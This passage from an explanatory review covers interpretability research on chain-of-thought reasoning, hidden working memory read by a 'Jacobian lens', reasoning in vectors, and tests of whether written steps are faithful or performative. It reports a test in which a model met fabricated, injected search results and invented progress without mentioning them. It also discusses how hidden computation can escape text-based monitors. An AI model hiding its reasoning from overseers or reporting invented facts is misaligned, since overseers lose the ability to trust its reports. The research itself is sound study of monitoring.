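Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied harder tasks in models similar to GPT-2. One task was the cup problem restricted to 60 of the possible orders. The model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. Trained on written states, it learned sequences up to 100 times as long as its number of layers, while transformers without written states failed on long sequences. Transformers without written states also failed on another 60-state task that lies within TC⁰, so a task can be possible for an architecture but hard for it to learn.

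Activation patching showed that attention heads bring the current move to the position of the latest written state, the same flow of information as in an iteration head. MLPs in the last few layers then compute the new state. Each new state can result from 60 of the 3,600 combinations of state and move. The researchers could match 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to one resulting state each. Two combinations activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons otherwise.

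The team then put errors into the scratchpad. The model still made nearly perfect predictions when they changed only states before the latest one, but its accuracy fell to 1.7% when they changed the latest state. A given move never takes two different states to the same result, so a model that uses the latest state should always be wrong when that state is wrong. A model that was merely confused by the error would also score badly, however, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

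This dependence on the latest token can also change with training. After the researchers trained a model on scratchpads with such errors, it gave the correct next state 89.6% of the time even when the latest state was wrong. They suggest that the model retrieved the correct state from the activations at an earlier step.

The learned procedure was less general than the one in the proofs. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 moves was right 99% of the time on sequences of 20, 87% on 22, 24% on 24 and never on 30. An LSTM stayed at 100% throughout. Even with the states written out, the transformer had evidently not learned a rule it could repeat indefinitely.

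### Changing a written value

Researchers can avoid the confusion problem by predicting the exact wrong answer that a changed value should produce. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to multiply numbers digit by digit and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid, moving only right or down. The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers.

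In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a digit of 1 and a carry of 2. The second is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, which gives a digit of 5. The researchers changed the first carry from 2 to 4 and let the model continue. With that carry, the second step becomes 63 + 4 = 67, and the product changes from 59451 to 59471. The model wrote 59471, as expected if it uses the written carry.

The model didn't always follow the changed value. In one case, a carry was changed from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently by copying 7967 from the question. Such shortcuts were the largest source of failed interventions in multiplication. Interventions succeeded more often on the grid task.

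Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "digit" and "carry" from the training examples but kept the numbers and symbols. Accuracy hardly changed and sometimes improved, so the stored values mattered more than readable sentences. They compare written tokens to variables in a computer program, which hold values for later instructions.

The model was also limited in how much it could compute between one stored value and the next. In the grid task, each cell's total is its own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left. When the team merged cells so that one step could require three such operations, accuracy hardly changed for one- and two-digit values but fell almost to zero for larger ones.

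These are strong causal results, but they come from a small model that the researchers had trained on steps in which each value determined the next. Larger general-purpose models learn from far more varied text. Pan and colleagues describe two 2024 studies of Llama 2 that found signs of the same mechanism. In one, MLP neurons held partial results such as carries. In the other, attention heads moved information between related items as the model worked through each part of a problem. The second study also found that the model was also computing an answer directly from the question at the same time. The two routes came together in later layers, so written steps can contribute to an answer without being its only source.

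### Why text makes steps useful

Limited depth can't explain every benefit of writing steps. The question "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes only two lookups, and a large model has enough layers for both, as Lindsey and colleagues' example of Dallas, Texas and Austin showed. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose in *Why think step by step?* that the steps help because of how training text is organised. An article on France names Paris as its capital, and an article on Paris describes its climate, but few articles directly connect France's capital to an oceanic climate. If the model writes "Paris" first, both of its predictions are of a kind common in its training text.

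Their proof uses a chain of variables in which the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and each variable has the same value as the one before it 80% of the time. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The learner has never seen A and C together, so its direct estimate is 0.5. It has seen the neighbouring pairs, but the training objective in the proof also pulls every estimate towards 0.5, so it might have learned 0.7 instead of 0.8 for each link. If it goes through B, its estimate is

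0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

This is still too low, but closer to 0.68. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, in this setting, going through the intermediate variables always gives a smaller bias than estimating directly. They call the difference a reasoning gap.

They also trained transformers on samples from networks of 100 connected variables and held out 25 pairs that never appeared together. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates for these pairs only when each training sample contained variables that were close together in the network. Steps the models generated themselves helped about as much as ideal ones. Training on small local samples and then reasoning in steps also required much less data than training on all the variables at once.

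These experiments suggest that local structure in training data can make written steps useful. They don't show how much of the benefit in a large language model comes from that structure, because ordinary text also contains many direct connections and worked explanations.

### Telling the benefits apart

Written steps can give a model more serial computation, an external memory, and a next token that is easier to predict. A single line of reasoning may provide all three benefits, but each can occur largely without the others.

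The cup problem mainly requires more serial computation. The model needs only the latest state from its scratchpad, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing earlier states had almost no effect. The benefit of this extra computation should be larger in models with fewer layers, and Li and colleagues found that written steps helped shallow models most.

Long multiplication relies much more on memory. To compute 3773 × 6821, Zhu and colleagues' model first writes 3773 × 1 = 3773, then calculates three more partial products before adding all four. It has to retrieve the first product many tokens after writing it. A direct test of this memory benefit is to change a stored value and check whether the later sum changes by the right amount.

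The question about France needs little of either, since it has only two steps and one intermediate result. The benefit of writing "Paris" depends on which facts appear together in training, so it should shrink if many sentences linking France's capital directly to its climate are added to the training data. Adding layers would not supply the missing connection.

Easier predictions can also reduce how much training a model needs. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 result that written steps can let a model learn a whole task from as few examples as its hardest single step requires. For parity, one step has only four cases, because the state and the input bit can each be 0 or 1. A model that learns to answer directly for rows of 20 bits must handle more than a million possible inputs. It could still learn to count the 1s, but the written steps make the rule much easier to find.

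## Working memory that is never written down

A model can also keep an intermediate result in its activations for later layers to use, without writing it down. Its limited number of layers is often enough for this, because many questions need only two or three dependent steps.

Lindsey and colleagues gave detailed evidence of such a hidden working memory in 2025. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with features for California in their question about Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", so the later layers seem to have used whatever place the middle layers supplied.

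The team also studied a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. This memory lasted longer than one pass, because attention heads in later passes could still read the planned word from the activations at the line break while the model chose the words before it.

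### A lens for words the model might say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for hidden working memory in newer Anthropic models. Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

If a researcher changes one activation slightly, the vectors at the top of the stack also change slightly, at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. It has an entry for every pair of numbers, one in the lower vector and one in the upper vector. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the team averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

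J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the vector at the top of the stack at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, the team multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual rescaling and its output matrix, W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

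The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. In an invented example, strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in all 20 prompts. It also raises the logit of "8" by 3 in one prompt about legs, but has no effect on "8" in the other 19. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.15 for "8", so the lens would label the direction "spider".

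Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken concept the model had to compute. The J-lens found that concept most reliably on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens mostly showed the answer instead. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the team considers an advantage in a tool for finding intermediate results.

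At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be made by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Its contents made sense only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that range, the readouts were mostly noise, and after it, they showed the token the model was about to write. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) find close parallels with conscious access in the brain but urge caution about them.

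Nanda (2026), who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why a model might develop such a memory. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before the question appears. Many later circuits could need "basketball", so having them all read it from the same direction is efficient. Models often use a concept by outputting its name, which may be why a lens based on output words can find that direction.

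### Swapping a spider for an ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the J-lens vectors for the two words, and V⁺ (its pseudoinverse) calculates how much of each is in h. The function σ exchanges these two amounts. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new activation is

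h′ = h − 4 × v(spider) + 4 × v(ant)

The swap leaves everything in h outside these two directions unchanged. When the team made the swap at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The same method worked on a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose earlier words. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

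Gurnee and colleagues then tried the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the correct intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer became the one that fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for an intermediate concept might still contain some of the answer. For example, "France" and "Paris" could share a general French direction, so swapping countries would partly swap capitals too. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should start to work at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. Nanda had considered the same alternative explanation and found this result convincing evidence against it.

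### Inside and outside the J-space

A concept may also have a representation that the J-lens doesn't find. To check how much this matters, the team built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations on prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They divided each probe into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-step questions:

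| What the team swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| Part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space therefore had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect was indirect. Later layers apparently used the remainder to work out the new concept and write that concept into the J-space. When the team prevented this, the remainder's effect almost disappeared.

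The 6% is harder to interpret than the 61%, because holding the J-space at its original values blocks the new concept but also keeps supplying the old one. If the remainder indicates France while the J-space still indicates China, the model may answer based on China even if the remainder could have determined the answer directly. Erasing the old concept from the J-space while keeping the new one out would test whether the remainder can determine the answer when the J-space doesn't contradict it.

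### Three results in one pass

The clearest example of a sequence is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any steps. The calculation gives 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 first ranked highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 did so roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the last few layers.

The team confirmed this order with a patch that didn't use the lens. They averaged the activations over many sums where the first result was 21 and over many where it wasn't, then added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. The patch changed the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown 21, but not at earlier or later layers. Patches for 42 and 49 also worked at the depths where those numbers had appeared. Nanda thinks this agreement between two methods rules out many of the ways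 the result could be an artefact of the lens.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later layers did arithmetic on these numbers rather than merely repeating them. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The model had evidently combined "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it.

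For the first addition, however, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have added them outside the J-space and written only the result there. The hidden working memory contains only some of the steps, and the lens can't show the rest.

### Work that bypasses the memory

Much of what a model does with a piece of information doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held over eight passages.

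In this case, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during every task, including the ones where changing it made no difference. So a readout, like an ordinary probe, is not enough to show that the model is using a concept.

Information can also stay out of the J-space until a question requires it. When a model continues a text with lines of equal width, it must keep track of the number of characters to break each line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-lens readout while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping numbers had no effect on the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, the count appeared, and swapping it changed the answer to match. The count appeared at even more positions when the model had to give the first letter of the number, which requires another step after counting.

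Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses this memory when it has to pass a result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, and bypasses it when the computation is routine. This fits their examples, but they say they can't predict whether a new task will use the memory. If "routine" means only that the model can still do the task after changes to the J-space, the distinction describes the results but doesn't explain them.

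The memory also has limited capacity. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens readout at any comma showed only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two in a single layer. With lists of animals or colours, however, a whole category of words appeared together after the first few items. So the 25 or so vectors active at once probably represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

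### Removing the memory

The team also removed the J-space's contents without targeting a particular concept. At every position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's components along them, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero.

The ablation barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of a text, or finding an answer in a passage. It hurt translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets much more, with scores well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not ablated. The ablated model could still write fluently, so the lower scores did not simply come from a general breakdown.

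On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the J-space contents did substantially less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that writing the steps puts into text what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

To solve the sum above directly, a model has to keep 21 and then 42 in its activations while higher layers finish the calculation. With a scratchpad, it can write 21 and then do only the next operation. If it can use either method, damage to the hidden memory should matter less when the results are also in the text. The team found this in one model, on one set of problems. The result supports the view that written steps serve as external memory, and implies that the model does some of the same work internally when it doesn't write them.

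The ablation may have enlarged the difference by deleting fewer of the important numbers when the model wrote its steps. The researchers spared the ten most likely next tokens in an undamaged run, to disrupt reasoning without preventing the model from saying the word it had chosen. Just before a model writes "42" in a worked solution, 42 is likely to be one of those ten tokens, so the ablation leaves it alone. When the model answers directly, the next token should be 49, so the ablation can remove the intermediate result, 42.

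This exemption probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It protects 42 only at the position where the model is about to write it. Once 42 is in the text, later passes receive it as an input below the damaged layers, so writing the number also protects it. It is unclear which effect is larger, or by how much. Researchers could measure this by sparing the same numbers in both formats, or by sparing none in either. They would also need to delete random directions of the same size, because direct answers to hard problems may be more vulnerable to any damage.

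### What the lens misses

The J-lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. It showed "black" where the model seemed to be representing "blackmail", and it has no vector for multi-token names such as Tchaikovsky. The team built another lens from prompts designed to lead up to particular words, including long ones. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this lens sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

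A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. If "spider", "ant" and "eight" all appear, the readout doesn't show which animal has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those are noise or concepts with no short name. They also can't tell whether the first third of the layers has no such memory or stores it in a form that the lens can't read.

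Many swaps failed. In one test, the team applied the same swap to prompts that asked different questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the team doubled the strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, but number swaps worked in none. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been weak in the J-space. Either the model used the concept outside the J-space, or the J-lens vector was a poor match for the direction the model used.

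These gaps affect how much the lens can contribute to safety. In one test, an auditing program gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results in its reply and reported invented progress in the field. At a position inside those results, the lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The reply mentioned none of this, so a supervisor who read only the reply would have missed it. But the absence of suspicious lens readings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a practised behaviour could bypass the J-space and a plan might have no single-token name. Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, with many false positives.

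### Replications on other models

The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, so results from models with public weights are especially valuable. Together with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. He says that this replicated the core claims, and he considers the evidence for a hidden working memory compelling. The individual results are more mixed:

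| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing which word the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in another language | Replicated |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

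The experiments that failed or gave unclear results include those that had provided the best evidence for several hidden steps in a row. On the two-step questions, the swaps in Qwen may have worked because pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, an explanation that the Sonnet 4.5 results had ruled out for that model. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from the model's weaker abilities. Until someone repeats those tests successfully on a model with public weights, the evidence for longer hidden calculations comes mostly from Anthropic's models.

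An informal replication on GPT-2 failed more clearly. On 60 test prompts, the logit lens recovered the model's own next token better than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 gave nearly the same results.

The small fitting sample is probably not the main reason, because Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to do better than the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5. The choice of test matters more, since next-token prediction is also the J-lens's weakest point in Sonnet 4.5, and the GPT-2 experiment didn't check whether the lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept. The poor results on later tokens are a more serious problem for the method, because its formula includes effects on later positions. But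 the larger of these two models has only 355 million weights and may do little multi-step reasoning within a forward pass. The failure is a reason not to assume the lens works on every model, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

### Computing behind unrelated text

A model can also do hidden work while it writes something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the text. Merely mentioning the problem had nearly the same effect as asking the model to concentrate on it, so the calculation may have been more automatic than deliberate.

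On similar tasks, the answer reached the top five of the J-lens readout in 95% of trials when the arithmetic was the only extra task, but in only 72% when the model also had to keep a concept such as citrus fruit in mind.

The copied sentence played much the same role as filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem but give the model more positions to compute at. A row of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens. In one task, models had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Small models trained to write dots before the answer solved lists that models without dots could not.

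The dots help on this task because the checks don't depend on one another. Different positions can test different groups of three, and the last position can check whether any test succeeded. Six items make 20 groups and twelve make 220, so extra positions are useful even though the number of layers stays the same. Dots can't help in the same way when each step needs the previous result, because the first layer receives the same token at every dot.

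The models learned to use the dots only when their training examples broke the problem into steps that could run in parallel. Examples with ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not teach them to do so. The experiment shows that filler can support hidden computation, but not that language models learn to use it this way from ordinary text.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) found that some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, solved more math problems without written reasoning when the prompt included filler tokens or repeated the problem. Repeating the problem may help because the model can read the second copy with the whole question already in context, so the gains from meaningless filler are better evidence that the extra token positions themselves matter. Neither result shows what the model computes at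 those positions. Finding out would require reading the model's activations there and intervening on them.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some developers train models to reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Such a model feeds a version of its final vector back in as its next input, whereas an ordinary model feeds back only the chosen token. It can repeat this several times before writing an answer. Each vector adds serial computation, as a written token does, but can carry much more information.

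In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained the same network to solve mathematics problems both with written steps and with a short series of vectors. The training also pushed the activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases, so that the vectors could replace the written steps. A model the size of GPT-2 did about as well on GSM8K with vectors as with written reasoning.

Later work on CODI reported that the model alternates between storing an intermediate result in one vector and computing the next result in the steps that follow. This would resemble a scratchpad without words. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, one vector might store 21 and a later one 42, with the multiplication done in between.

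A readout alone could be misleading about such a cycle, because the model might compute at every step but hold the results in a readable form only at some of them. The other steps would then appear to store nothing. A better test is to replace the vector that supposedly stores 21 with one from a problem where the first result is 30. If the model uses that vector as a store, it should answer 67. Replacing the vector at a computing step should have a different effect, depending on which part of the calculation it interrupts. A successful test would apply only to the kind of problem the model was trained on.

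Continuous vectors lack the protection against small errors that discrete tokens give, and people can't read them directly. Nanda thinks tools like the J-lens could be especially useful for models that reason in vectors, but he warns that long training on this kind of reasoning may move their representations away from the directions that correspond to words. The lens would then be less reliable in the models with no written reasoning to check.

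## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can work out an answer in the text it writes or in its activations, so correct steps followed by a correct answer can arise in three ways. The model may have computed the answer through the steps, with each step using earlier ones. It may have reached the answer first and then written steps that justify it. Or it may have computed one answer directly from the question and another through the text at the same time, as researchers have seen in Llama 2.

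### What happens when someone changes a step

These possibilities predict different results when a researcher interferes with a step. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The written solution includes the line B = 5, and the answer is 6. A researcher could delete that line, change it to B = 7, or resample it by cutting the text off just before the line and letting the model continue many times.

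| How the model got 6 | Delete B = 5 | Change it to B = 7 | Resample the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the steps | It has to work out B again, or it gets the answer wrong | It answers 8 | The answer changes with the value it writes for B |
| Before the steps | It answers 6 | It answers 6 | It answers 6 whatever it writes for B |
| By both routes | It usually answers 6, but less reliably | It answers 8 on some problems and 6 on others | The answer changes, but less often than B does |

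Resampling has the advantage that the model itself writes the alternative steps. Suppose 95% of the continuations with B = 5 end in the answer 6, but only 15% of those with another value do. The step then changes the share ending in 6 by 80 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed reasoning sentence by sentence and identified the steps that causally affected the final answer. Older tests mostly judge a whole response, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, and don't show what each step contributed. But resampling requires many new continuations for every step, and Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning Theater* that the computation required can be prohibitive for very large models or very long reasoning.

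### Altered steps

Lanham and colleagues introduced early versions of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or corrupted it and checked whether the answer changed. Often it didn't. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied by task, and larger models tended to depend on it less.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a stricter version. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Asking for the answer in a new turn would have let the model start again from the question. The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

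| Test | Gemma-2-9B's usual accuracy | Error carried through: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on tests that were harder for them. The type of alteration could explain part of this difference, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two tests. However, the error carried through only 6.5% of the time when they inserted false statements on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. So the task matters a great deal, although the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In a random sample checked by hand, the error had carried through in 24% of cases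 on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

Jia and Mu consider the differences within MMLU their cleanest evidence because all its questions have the same format. The rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on "global facts". But questions about global facts mostly need recall, so a long chain of steps can't explain the high rate. If a model recalls a fact only weakly, its answer may follow a confidently worded false statement in its own text. That would mean tampered text can influence the answer, but it wouldn't show that the model normally computes such answers in writing.

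The low rates for the DeepSeek model are also ambiguous. Its developers trained it on the output of a reasoning model, which is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long solutions and check them. If the DeepSeek model corrects the altered step in writing, its answer may still depend on the rest of the text. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from silent cases, where a model ignored the change without mentioning it, by using another language model as the judge. For Gemma, the share of silent cases ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. Human judgments were closest to the judge's results under the instructions that gave 89%.

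Repetition in the text can also hide a step's effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on one step at a time mostly failed because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A step's effect also depends on the structure of the problem. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting one category of step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points overall, but by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark where the steps depend closely on one another.

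If the corrupted part of a solution includes the line "The answer is 42", the model can copy 42 without using any of the earlier steps, so a changed answer is not enough to show that the model reasoned from them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this on GSM8K by removing only the answer line. In a model with three billion weights, the effect of corrupting the end of the solution shrank almost twentyfold. The models it tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, tended to follow an explicit answer line when one was present. Jia and Mu partly avoid this problem by deleting everything after the altered step, but some of the statements they insert give a wrong answer outright.

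### When the answer becomes readable

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the steps, a probe should be able to find that answer early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests this at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last point before the steps begin. It builds a probe from the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, and checks whether the probe predicts the answers to new questions. Kudo and colleagues, discussing a 2025 report with the same title, note that this method worked for questions about sports, which a model can answer from memory, but not for a logical deduction task. The 2026 study also used directions built this way to steer the answer, according to Han, Kim and Jeon in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026).

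Boppana and colleagues followed the answer throughout the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each text, they tried to predict the final multiple-choice answer in three ways:

- A probe used the activations from all the text so far. Probes on a single position did little better than chance.
- Forced answering interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately.
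- A monitor, which was another language model, read only the text and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate near the start, well before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The team measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the two benchmarks, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

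In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. One response about the term "New World Order" began with a statement that the model needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. But on a question about Python code, the probe's top answer was initially one that fitted Python 2, and it changed after the text mentioned that the question was about Python 3. Instances of reconsidering, backtracking or announcing a realisation were about half as frequent in the responses with high confidence throughout.

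An early readable answer shows that the model could have answered without the steps, but the steps may still have affected the answer it gave. The Python case shows that the leading answer can change along the way. The monitor's instructions also allowed it to give no answer, which was reasonable while the text was still comparing four options. Still, where the probe's confidence starts high and stays there, the steps can't have had much effect on which answer the model chose.

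A probe that seems to detect the answer a model has chosen can also be detecting only the word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this on problems where Qwen3.5-4B wrote out several candidate answers. They placed probes just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, while one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Accuracy for the final answer rose from 18% at 16 tokens before the model stated its conclusion to 86% at one token before.

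This is a serious problem for probes tested only near mentions of the answer, but it probably doesn't explain the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison on MMLU with Qwen3-8B, using a probe that covered all the reasoning so far. The probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next name. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

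A model can also settle on its answer partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely each answer was after every step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved between tentative guesses, then became highly confident in one answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps didn't change that answer's probability, and stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Here the early steps may produce the answer while the later ones only restate or check it, so it would be misleading to call the whole text faithful or unfaithful.

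Probes can detect some decisions only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes for the decision did about as well as a baseline that used only the text. Their score then rose from 0.68 or less to 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with a decision formed through the reasoning, but the paper cautions that a probe at the end may pick up a conclusion the model has just written.

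### Sub-answers that appear during the writing

Kudo and colleagues found the clearest case of models computing answers through the written steps. The nine models they tested had between 3 and 34 billion weights and solved the problems almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer, position and variable, and ensured that no sum appeared in both the training and test sets.

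In the problem with A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, the best probes on the question predicted A only 18–26% of the time. During the written solution, they reached 93–100%. The values also became readable in the right order, B before A. Probes could predict B 29–67% of the time before the solution began, depending on the model, so some models may have started on the easier sum while reading the question. In a problem with an unnecessary third variable, no probe predicted that variable's value more than 44% of the time, which suggests that the model didn't compute it.

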